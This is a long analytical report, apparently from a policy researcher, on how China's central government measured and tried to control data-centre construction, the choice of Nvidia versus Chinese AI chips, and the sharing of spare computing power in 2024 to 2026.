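Some of those servers may have been in company offices, laboratories or small sites that officials did not count. Others were probably worn out or still in their boxes. Before the 2025 survey, the central government seems to have had a fairly good estimate of ordinary computing power but a much poorer one of AI chips, which would explain why the three agencies asked companies for chip numbers.

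Everlyn and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis track just over 1,000 facilities, with an average size of up to 24 megawatts. Their count may be consistent with the 7,000 licensed centres, since many of those are probably far smaller. The 7,000 excludes centres that companies built only for themselves, which need no licence.

Estimates of electrical power agree more closely than counts of centres. CAICT reports 10.43 million standard racks in March 2025, which at 2.5 kilowatts each is about 26 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's total is a little lower even though it is from 18 months later, perhaps because the firm leaves out thousands of small sites.

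Electricity use offers a further check. Computing facilities consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to China Electronics News (2026), an average draw of about 19 gigawatts. If two-thirds of that went to servers, in line with the official efficiency target, and the rest to cooling and other equipment, the servers drew about 13 gigawatts, or half the capacity of the racks. This is consistent with many racks being empty or lightly used, and it makes a national capacity far below 20 gigawatts unlikely.

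Everlyn and colleagues write that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Differences in scope could account for much of this. SemiAnalysis lists 24 gigawatts of existing capacity, about 20 gigawatts of projects with expected completion dates, and 30 gigawatts of other announced projects. An analyst who added all three would get about 74 gigawatts, three times the existing capacity, while one who counted only AI data centres would get much less than 24.

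### Ignorance or control?

The survey can be read as proof that the central government did not know how much computing power the country had. The NDRC would hardly have needed to ask for the number of chips if MIIT had collected reliable figures. CAICT's description of the online register does not mention the number or origin of chips. Five months after the survey, CAICT was still writing about an "unclear baseline".

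The survey is good evidence that the government lacked information about chips, but much weaker evidence that it lacked information about buildings. MIIT had counted data centres each year and knew roughly how many racks they contained. The NDRC may have wanted the same information in its own format, or wanted to learn about planned projects while it tightened its scrutiny of new ones.

The survey can also be read as proof of the state's power to get information. Three central agencies agreed on one set of questions, and companies in the country's largest city had less than a week to answer. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, had to assemble its database building by building, from mostly Chinese-language sources, in a market where the biggest tenant publishes no accounts.

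The government could make companies return the survey forms quickly, which shows that they take its orders seriously. But a dishonest owner can fill in a form as quickly as an honest one. To know whether the answers were true, officials would have needed inspections, suppliers' sales records or data taken directly from the machines.

MIIT chose the last of these. Huanqiu reports that in January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources, with checks on data quality, in all 31 provincial-level regions and at major companies by the end of the year. Zhu had described a slower schedule the previous August, when 10 regions had linked their platforms to the national one and the rest were due to follow by 2028.

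By September 2026 all 31 had connected, according to Xinhua. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said the system made it possible to determine the country's computing stock, but he did not say that anyone had finished doing so.

A province can connect before all of its data centres do. Shanghai was among the first 10 regions to connect, in August 2025, but in 2026 its data bureau and telecom regulator were still inviting computing suppliers to apply to join the city's monitoring platform. Suppliers that joined had to promise to report the type and amount of their computing power.

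Wider coverage also makes the official growth figures harder to interpret. AI compute rose by only 5% between March and June 2025, then doubled in the second half of the year. It reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Companies certainly installed many new chips in that time, but the provinces were also connecting their platforms, so some of the increase may be older equipment that officials had not counted before.

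## Beijing's limits on new projects in 2024 and 2025

The NDRC restricted new data centres before it had the results of the survey. It and other agencies published the first limits in July 2024. The NDRC then applied stricter, unpublished limits to projects planned after 20 March 2025, four weeks before Shanghai sent out its survey notice. Xi Jinping added his criticism in July 2025.

### The July 2024 action plan

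The July 2024 action plan is mainly about saving energy. The ministries set targets for the end of 2025. They wanted companies to fill at least 60% of the country's rack space with servers and to put more than 60% of new computing capacity in the eight hub regions. They also wanted the national average power usage effectiveness (PUE) to fall below 1.5. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment, so at 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much electricity as the computing equipment does.

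Some English-language reports wrongly treat the 60% goal as a measure of use. Sixth Tone writes that the NDRC wanted at least 60% of data centres "online" by the end of 2025, and The Strategist makes a similar mistake. The ministries set no figure for how much companies should use their computing resources, saying only that the rate in the hubs should be well above the national average. A reader who takes 60% as a utilisation target would wrongly conclude from CAICT's figure of 36.8% for 2025 that China had missed it badly.

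The plan's main limit on construction was that, in principle, cities where servers filled less than 50% of the rack space were not to plan new clusters or large data centres. In 2013, MIIT and other agencies defined a large data centre as one with at least 3,000 standard racks, or 7.5 megawatts of equipment, which is enough for about 6,000 H100s.

Most of the AI centres that stood idle in 2024 were much smaller. Even one with 200 eight-chip servers, the top of the range that Hong Rui gave for some early centres, needed only about 800 standard racks, so the limit would not have stopped anyone from building another like it. The ministries only encouraged cities to merge small centres or replace their old equipment.

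The plan was enforced mainly through the energy review. The ministries told reviewers to be strict and required new large centres to have a PUE of 1.25 or less, or 1.2 in the hubs. Inspectors were to look for companies that had built without a review or faked their energy savings. The plan did not require them to check whether a centre had customers, so an efficient design could pass even if nobody needed the computing power.

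The ministries also told local governments to withdraw the electricity discounts they had created for energy-intensive industries. This could have done more than the 50% rule to discourage unnecessary building, because cheap power had helped attract speculators.

### What "in principle" allowed

A hypothetical city has 10,000 standard racks, 4,500 of them filled, and wants a centre with 10,000 H100s. The servers would draw about 12.5 megawatts, as much as 5,000 standard racks, so the project counts as large. The city has filled only 45% of its racks, which puts it under the 50% line. Officials who still wanted the centre would have several ways to build it.

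They could ask for an exception to the "in principle" rule. The plan does not specify who may grant one, on what grounds, or whether the decision must be published. Whoever did the energy review would probably decide. Under Inner Mongolia's rules, the regional commission reviews projects of this size, and it is part of a government that may want the investment as much as the city does.

The city could also build in two phases of 2,500 racks and present each as a medium-sized project, or seek a place for the centre in the national plan for AI. The ministries told local governments to speed up the energy review and guarantee the power supply for AI centres in that plan, in the same document that slowed other projects. Local officials therefore had a strong reason to argue that a new AI centre belonged in the plan.

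There were good reasons to avoid an absolute ban. A city's empty racks may be in old buildings that cannot power or cool AI servers, and local companies may still need AI chips. A ban would also have contradicted another part of the plan, under which companies were to prioritise the hub clusters for large centres. By Hanso's figures, racks in three of those clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, were well under half full, so the 50% rule discouraged large centres there.

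### The restrictions of March 2025

The NDRC's next restrictions covered the small projects that the 2024 plan had not. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the commission had tightened its scrutiny of data centres planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. To filter out weak projects, it also set requirements including a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum utilisation rate, according to one person familiar with the matter, who gave no figures.

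Requiring a purchase agreement would have addressed the main failure of 2023, when builders bought chips without knowing who would use them. A builder who must find a customer before spending the money learns about weak demand in time. But a city could ask another company it owns to sign, and the agreement would then prove only that the city wanted the centre. It is not known whether the NDRC required the buyer and seller to be unrelated, as Yizhuang does for its vouchers.

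The utilisation threshold is harder to apply because an unbuilt centre has no utilisation rate. Officials would have to accept the builder's forecast or look at utilisation in existing centres nearby. The second method would require reliable local figures, which the central government was still trying to collect.

The NDRC did not publish these rules, so they worked mainly as window guidance to local planning offices. Some local governments got around the limits by working through private companies and state firms, as Huanqiu's interviews showed. Officials probably did not enforce the purchase-agreement rule everywhere either, since *Economic Daily* was still recommending such agreements in November 2026.

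### Xi's question

At a July 2025 meeting in Beijing on urban development, Xi complained that local governments always proposed the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles (mostly electric). "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to the *People's Daily* article quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

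A rebuke from Xi can matter more to an official's career than a published guideline. But Xi did not name any provinces that should stop, and officials could easily agree that not every province needed AI and still believe that theirs did. Chongqing, which later published its draft plan for rapid expansion, had a stronger case than most because it was in one of the national hubs.

Other central authorities raised similar concerns. Chinascope's *Xi Jinping Unusually Criticized Local Governments for Over-Focusing on “New Energy” and AI* reports that Premier Li Qiang criticised "disorderly competition" in electric vehicles, and that a senior party commission on the economy called for tighter control of local investment to prevent duplication. Xi may have been criticising officials for following his own earlier instruction too eagerly, since analysts cited in the article thought local governments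 had been responding to his campaign for "new productive forces", his term for advanced industries.

In August 2025 the NDRC said it would encourage innovation and moderate competition in emerging industries but firmly stop "blind" imitation, according to a commentary in *Beijing Daily*. A year later it gave the same warning about robots. The phrase had become standard, and the commentary doesn't mention a penalty for ignoring the warning in either case.

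The NDRC was more specific about data centres that November. Its spokesman, Li Chao, acknowledged that some computing facilities were still small and scattered. *China Energy News* reported that new large centres would in principle have to be in the hub clusters, while small, inefficient ones would merge or close. This was stricter than in 2024, when the ministries had only asked builders to give the clusters priority, but the words "in principle" still allowed exceptions.

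### Did companies build less?

China's total computing stock kept growing quickly. The rack figure for the end of 2025 is from the NDA's annual report, as summarised by CCPIT, and the latest figure is from Hualong's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026).

| | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard racks | 10.43 million | 13.73 million | 15.56 million (reported in October) |
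| AI compute (EFLOPS) | 748 | 1,590 | 2,185 (June) |

The number of racks rose by about half in around 18 months, and wider official monitoring probably explains less than half of that increase.

However, growth in 2025 is weak evidence that builders ignored the NDRC. Centres take so long to build that nearly all that opened in 2025 were already planned when the March restrictions took effect. For the same reason, the restrictions can't explain the slow growth of AI compute between March and June 2025.

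New contracts are a better test, because buyers sign them long before a centre opens. TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) counted more than 158 data-centre contracts worth at least 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in the first seven months of 2026. Their number and total value were both more than 18% higher than a year earlier. The count is incomplete and relies on public tenders, so it probably misses much of what private companies buy. It suggests that buyers who use public tenders were still ordering large data centres more than a year after the NDRC's restrictions, though they might have ordered even more without the restrictions.

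The restrictions may have shifted construction towards the fewer, bigger sites that the ministries wanted. According to CCPIT, China had 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025. But customers who wanted to train large models also preferred bigger sites, so demand may also explain these clusters.

### Why buyers cancelled projects

Reuters found 11 cancelled data-centre projects in government procurement documents for 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months that followed, or about six times as many per year. Reuters took the increase as a sign that local governments were worried about their returns.

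The increase looks less dramatic beside the growth in state investment that the same documents show.

| | 2023 | 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled projects | 11 | Over 100 |
| State investment | 2.4 billion yuan | 37.1 billion yuan |
| Cancellations per billion yuan | 4.6 | About 2.7 |

Cancellations fell relative to the money spent. The comparison is rough, because projects may have become larger and Reuters doesn't say how many projects buyers started. But cancellations could have risen from 11 to more than 100 simply because buyers announced many more projects.

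The NDRC's orders are also unlikely to be the main cause because the 18 months began around January 2024, half a year before the action plan and more than a year before the March restrictions. Demand for training and rents for chips both fell over that period, which gave buyers a strong reason to withdraw without being told to. Some cancellations may also have been routine, since China's procurement law requires a buyer to cancel a tender if too few qualified firms bid, and the buyer can then issue it again.

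Reuters gives only the total number of cancellations, but monthly figures would help to separate these causes. If cancellations of small local projects jumped in April 2025 while private companies kept building similar centres, that would be good evidence of the NDRC's influence.

### Whether China met the 60% target

At the end of June 2026, servers filled 71.4% of the country's rack space, according to an MIIT official quoted in Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). China very probably met its target for the end of 2025, though MIIT does not seem to have published a rate for that date.

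If the rate had still been below 60% at the end of 2025, companies would have had fewer than 8.2 million filled racks. To reach 71.4% by June, they would have had to fill at least 1.6 million more in six months, even if nobody built a new rack. That many racks hold about 4 gigawatts of equipment. The AI compute added in those months was equal to about 600,000 H100s, which need less than 1 gigawatt. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, and companies install other servers too, but an increase of 4 gigawatts is still hard to believe.

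The restrictions probably contributed little to the high rack-up rate. Limits on construction raise the rate by keeping down the number of new racks, but that number grew very fast. The rate could stay high only because companies installed servers even faster, and rising demand for AI gave them reason to do so without the restrictions. The ministries also gave no starting figure in the 2024 plan, so it is unclear how ambitious the target was.

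A rate of 71.4% still leaves about 4 million standard racks empty, and many of the filled ones are little used. Guo reports that centres with 10,000-card clusters generally have servers in more than 70% of their racks but use only 25 to 40% of those servers' capacity. At a rack-up rate of 70%, such a centre comfortably meets the national target while using 18 to 28% of the capacity it has room for.

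China also reached the target for the hubs. In August 2025 the head of the NDA said that the eight hubs had more than 60% of new computing capacity (China Daily, 2025). Gao (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that they held 80% of the country's AI compute by December. The target was easy to reach because the hub regions include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where companies wanted to build anyway. Guo puts 56% of AI compute in eastern China and 33% in the west.

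### Penalties and the steel campaign

Neither Reuters nor the NDRC's later statements name an official or company that the government punished for building an unnecessary data centre. Investigators pursued several of Guizhou's big-data officials, but for suspected corruption. The checks known to have taken place were about energy. In 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization repeated its annual energy inspection, which a centre could pass without having any customers.

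The central government was much harsher with the steel industry. In February 2016 the State Council set out to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of annual steelmaking capacity within five years. Provinces received their own quotas, and inspectors could check whether a company had dismantled a furnace. That December the State Council disciplined officials in Hebei and Jiangsu, including vice-governors, over two mills that had broken the rules.

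Steelmakers reached the upper figure for capacity cuts by 2018, two years early. But China's steel output rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than 1 billion in 2020, because some of the closed capacity had already been idle and the remaining mills produced more when demand recovered. Even with quotas and punishments, the government controlled capacity, its chosen measure, better than output.

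The data-centre campaign had weaker tools and a less clear aim than the campaign to cut total steel capacity. The government set no quota for closing centres, and a rack-up rate is easier to manipulate than a count of demolished furnaces. The aim was less clear because the government also wanted more computing power.

A newer campaign targets excessive competition in solar panels and electric vehicles. MIIT said in January 2026 that the campaign was showing its first results, according to Huanqiu's *工信部启动第二阶段6G技术试验* (2026). The ministry was assessing its own work, and it is too early to know how long the results will last. The *Beijing Daily* commentary argues for acting sooner, saying that overbuilding in both industries was very expensive to correct.

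### Restraint and the call for more AI

While the NDRC was warning against too many projects, other parts of the government were encouraging more. In September 2025, six months after the March restrictions, CAICT wrote that the gap between computing demand and supply kept widening. In April 2026 China's leaders made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, with those for water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

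The two messages are compatible in theory. A country can have too many small centres with poor chips and too few large ones with good chips, which is roughly how Guo describes China's position. Sensible policy would then stop the first kind and speed up the second. But the two are hard to tell apart before construction, because almost any applicant can describe a planned centre as advanced and badly needed, and the local officials who see a project first also want the investment.

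The NDRC's position softened in 2026. At a press conference in June, Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, while the NDRC and other departments would coordinate and guide. Li reported that AI compute had reached 2.5 times its level of a year earlier and expected rapid growth to continue, but did not present this growth as a problem.

The commission still tried to influence where and how companies built. In July 2026 it announced a requirement to plan data centres together with renewable power, which gives officials another reason to refuse a badly placed project. But the requirement concerns power supply, so a centre can meet it and still lack customers.

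At a meeting on 30 July, the NDRC told planning officials across the country to build computing facilities in an "orderly" way. It also told them to stop the fall in investment and press ahead with the six networks. A local official who approved an unnecessary computing centre could therefore claim to be supporting investment, as the NDRC had asked.

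## Orders to use Chinese chips

While the NDRC was trying to limit the number of data centres, other regulators gave orders about the chips inside them. From August 2025 they told technology companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips, and that autumn they reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Beijing has had more success with these orders than with its limits on construction, although US export controls and a shortage of Chinese chips make that success hard to measure.

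### What officials ordered

Officials gave these orders privately, and no text is known to be public. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people quoted in the press.

In August 2025, regulators asked Chinese firms to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports*. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to comply with US export rules. The Financial Times first wrote that the order covered all Nvidia AI chips but then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech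 Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

On 5 November 2025, Reuters reported a rule that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Owners of centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters's two sources did not identify the body that issued the rule, and said it was unclear whether it applied to the whole country.

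The rule could cover most of the industry or a small part of it, depending on what counts as state money. If cheap land or a tax break counts, very few centres would be exempt. Reuters wrote that most Chinese data centres had received state money, and put the total for AI centres at more than $100 billion since 2021. That is nearly 20 times the state investment Reuters had found in procurement documents for 2023 to mid-2025, so the two figures must measure different things.

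In January 2026 the dispute moved to the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is still better for training than the Chinese alternatives. The US government had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) reported on 8 January that Chinese officials had asked firms to pause their orders. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* reports that the following week customs authorities told customs agents the chip was not permitted to enter the country, and officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One source called this "basically a ban for now".

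Officials did not define "necessary", though The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research labs as an example. Vague wording had helped local governments get around the 2024 action plan. Here it made the order harder to get around, because a company that wanted H200s had to ask permission from the officials who had told it not to buy them.

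Beijing later relaxed the ban slightly. In July it told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August under individual import licences.

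### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered up to half off electricity bills to large data centres that used Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. The discounts came after technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of running Chinese chips, according to China Economic Review's *China offers tech giants cheap power*.

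Those chips are 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to the newspaper's figures, as relayed in Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency*. If that means 30 to 50% less computing per unit of electricity, a job that costs 100 yuan in electricity on H20s would cost about 143 to 200 yuan on Chinese chips at the same electricity price.

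| Efficiency compared with the H20 | Full price | Half price |
|---|---|---|
| 30% lower | 143 yuan | 71 yuan |
| 50% lower | 200 yuan | 100 yuan |

A full 50% discount would therefore cancel the extra cost even for the least efficient chips, but many centres probably gained less. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which implies a starting price of 0.8 yuan, more than twice what data centres in Ulanqab pay.

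The saving is also small compared with the price of the chips. In ChinaTalk's model of a site with Huawei servers, half-price power would save about $175 million over three years, or 4% of what the servers cost. That might persuade a company undecided between two chips, but would be unlikely to persuade one that needed Nvidia chips to train a model. The provinces offered cash as well, reportedly enough to run a data centre for about a year.

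### How companies responded

The big technology companies seem to have obeyed quickly. After the September order, they told their suppliers to stop all work on the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*. Obeying disrupted the companies fairly little, because they had planned to buy only tens of thousands of these chips, while Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million AI chips to China in the first half of that year.

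ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, partly because it feared that the US would cut off supply. Two employees told The Information that Chinese regulators then barred the company from using them in new data centres, which left it with chips it could not use (Liu, *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*).

The rule on state funding also stopped some construction. One of Reuters's sources said a private company had put a project in a north-western province on hold before breaking ground, because the project had received state money and was going to use Nvidia chips. This is only one project described by one person, but it is better evidence of central control than anything known about the NDRC's limits on new projects, because the source linked the decision directly to the order.

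Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's market share fell to 34%, compared with an estimate of 55% for 2025 as a whole quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

These figures count every chip equally, so they don't show which chips are used for the most demanding work. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese chips had more than half of the market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

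### Beijing's orders or American controls?

Nvidia's falling share is weak evidence that companies obeyed Beijing, because the US was restricting the same chips and companies may have bought Huawei's for lack of an alternative. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists both American export rules and Chinese import approvals as causes of the decline.

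Individual chips make better tests, because the two governments treated them differently.

| Nvidia chip | US rules on sales to China | Beijing's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000D | Allowed | Told firms to cancel orders | Firms stopped work on it |
| H200 | Case by case | Near-ban, then small quotas | About 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Allowed | No reported ban | Orders far above supply |
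| B300 | Banned | – | Sold on the black market |

The clearest case is the H200, whose import Beijing restricted during a shortage, against the wishes of some of China's most powerful companies. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for delivery in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz, and by May the US had approved sales to ten of them. In November about 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would supply roughly 590 EFLOPS at FP16, more than a quarter of China's official AI compute in June 2026.

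The same companies sought Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards when no order seems to have stopped them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). So the companies had not come to prefer Chinese chips. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had asked for, so low deliveries in 2027 would be weak evidence that the companies were obeying instructions to use Chinese chips.

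Chinese manufacturers could not fill the gap either. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by about half that number. The country's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity in November, according to Kok and colleagues, and US sanctions limited the equipment it could buy to expand.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

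Many restricted chips reached China anyway. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (about $3 billion) designed around Nvidia's H100, H200 or H800 (*Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, AsiaOne, 2026). The total includes buildings and power systems. Reuters reported that some projects were already running, while others existed only as plans.

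Several of the buyers were universities or ventures backed by local governments, which the rule on state funding should reach most easily. One site in Gansu was expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of 2026, a year after the rule. Some of these projects may not have broken the rule, because officials may have allowed those that were far enough along, and Reuters does not give the date of each plan. But if the rule applied nationwide, local governments were evidently still finding ways to plan projects that used foreign chips.

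Smuggling can't be measured directly, but prices suggest how hard the chips had become to get. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bans from sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a similar black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Prices should not have risen so far if smugglers could easily bring in as many chips as buyers wanted.

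Some smuggled equipment was very advanced. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* that Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips at a data centre in China and traced one GB300 server rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte.

Chinese firms got around the restrictions on a much larger scale by renting chips in other countries, which was legal. Data centres abroad supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to them, according to an analyst at Hutong Research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the overseas capacity available to them would equal about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026. China's official total for AI computing power in June equals about 2.2 million H100s. Overseas capacity would therefore make up about 31% of the two combined, close to the analyst's estimate.

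Beijing does not seem to have objected to this. The arrangements for the H200 required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Companies could therefore follow the orders at home and still train their models on American chips abroad, so a data centre full of Huawei chips in Guizhou is weak evidence of which chips its owner uses for its best models.

### Why chips are easier to control than buildings

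A company can file a data centre with any of hundreds of county and district offices, many of which want the project, but legally imported chips have to pass through customs, which the central government runs. Beijing can block these imports or allow a particular company to import a set number of chips, as it did in 2026 when several internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s.

Regulators also have far fewer companies to watch. Three companies placed about half of all Chinese orders for the RTX Pro 5500, whereas the building boom involved more than 500 projects. The large internet companies need the Cyberspace Administration's approval for other parts of their business, including new AI models for the public, so they have good reason to obey an unpublished instruction. On the supply side, IDC tracks only 11 Chinese makers of AI chips.

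Local officials also have less reason to resist an order to buy Huawei chips, because they still get the building, the racks and the petaflops. The order conflicts with their interests mainly when Chinese chips are unavailable and complying would stall the project.

Import licences also give the central government a record of who bought which foreign chips. This record would be more reliable than the forms companies filled in for the 2025 survey, but it leaves out smuggled chips and doesn't show whether anyone is using the legally imported ones.

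This control is weaker once the chips are in the country. Someone has to enforce the rule on state-funded centres by visiting a site, identifying the chips and making the owner remove them. The central government would probably depend on local offices for much of that work, and the projects Reuters found suggest that some offices were not doing it.

### Mixed chips are harder to rent out

The orders also made it harder for some centres to find customers. Even a program adapted for Huawei's chips needs more work before it runs on another Chinese brand. After Huawei, the largest Chinese suppliers in IDC's figures are Alibaba's chip unit with 7% of the market, Cambricon with 5% and Baidu's Kunlun with 4%. A centre that buys whichever Chinese chip is in stock may have very few potential customers.

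The rule on state funding could create mixed centres. Suppose a city-owned company planned a centre with 2,000 cards and had installed 800 Nvidia cards when the rule took effect. Because the project is more than 30% complete, officials might let the company keep those cards if it buys Huawei cards for the remaining 1,200. A customer who wants 2,000 identical cards would then have to go elsewhere, and one whose software runs only on Nvidia cards could rent at most 800. If customers rent all the Nvidia cards but only a quarter of the Huawei ones, utilisation is 55%.

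Large companies can manage this better than small centres because they have engineers to adapt the software and enough work to fill several groups of chips. Inference is also affected less than training because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Beijing's preference for Nvidia chips in training and Chinese chips in inference therefore makes sense, but it does little to help a small local centre with a few hundred cards of each kind.

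### Where things stood in late 2026

The rule on state-funded centres was probably still in force at the end of November 2026, since nobody had reported its withdrawal. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft plan for a $295 billion national network that would require 80% Chinese technology. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it held some US licences.

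The US was also closing off Chinese firms' access to computing power rented abroad. In early November, Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department required data centres outside the US to get a licence before providing significant computing power to Chinese clients. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips then refused to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms.

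Tencent said its next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Buyers such as DeepSeek were already waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that he expected fierce competition for computing power inside China. He thought start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were the most exposed, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals.

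## The national network for sharing spare computing power

Beijing's remedy for idle computing centres is to connect them, so that a customer anywhere in China can rent chips in any of them. A start-up in Shanghai that can't find computing power nearby could then use idle machines in Gansu. By late 2026 central agencies were monitoring a large part of the country's AI capacity, but they had done much less to move work from one centre to another.

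### What MIIT planned in 2025

MIIT set out the scheme in May 2025 in its *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting computing power. The ministry wanted common standards and rules by 2026. It also planned to give every pool of machines a code recording its owner, industry, location, type and specification, so that customers could search for what they needed. It aimed to have "basically" connected the country's public computing power by 2028.

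The plan does not define "public" (公共), but it refers to the public computing power of leading companies. The word therefore probably means capacity that owners offer to outside customers, whether or not the state owns it. Chips that ByteDance or Alibaba keep for their own models would then fall outside the goal, and MIIT could meet it without connecting some of the country's best clusters.

At a conference in June 2025, Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer at CAICT, described a more ambitious system in which a state-run cloud would organise and schedule the work. "Everything will be handed over to our cloud," Chen said, according to the Reuters report in Malay Mail. Users would state how much computing power and network capacity they needed, without having to think about which chips they got.

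MIIT's written plan divides the work among several platforms rather than giving one cloud that much authority. A national platform issues the codes, monitors operations and publishes market information, while regional and industry platforms match customers with suppliers. The plan calls for pilots in "M" regions and "N" industries, leaving the numbers open. MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the ministry had approved 17 regional nodes by the end of June 2026.

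The NDA has organised its own platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power, which it still calls a trial. More than 20 dispatch operators had joined by August 2026, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). There are multiple platforms at the local level too. Shanghai's 2026 notice to computing suppliers covers two, one for monitoring and dispatch in the city and one for connections in the Yangtze River Delta.

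Technical standards are further along. Wen and Wang report that officials had published all nine technical documents for the network by August 2025. Topics include how a centre connects, how it pools its chips and how operators schedule work.

### The June 2026 action plan

Seven departments signed another plan on 1 June 2026, the Action Plan to Promote the Coordinated Development of Large, Medium-Sized and Small Enterprises in the Platform Economy (*促进平台经济大中小企业协同发展行动方案（2026—2028年）*), and released it later that month. The seven are MIIT, the NDRC, the NDA, the Cyberspace Administration, the science and commerce ministries, and the market regulator.

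Most of the plan concerns internet companies and their dealings with smaller firms. Xinhua's *China unveils action plan on coordinated development of platform enterprises* (2026) lists its aims as more openness and closer cooperation on innovation between these companies and smaller firms. By 2028 the departments want at least 100 pilot projects in which internet platforms open their resources to others. None of the plan's main targets specifies an amount of computing power.

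As quoted in 金融界's *七部门：推动算力资源开放 引导平台企业联通分布式算力资源及纳管平台* (2026), the short passage on computing directs officials to connect and pool computing power, guide internet platforms to link their scattered machines, and continue work on the national platform for monitoring and dispatch.

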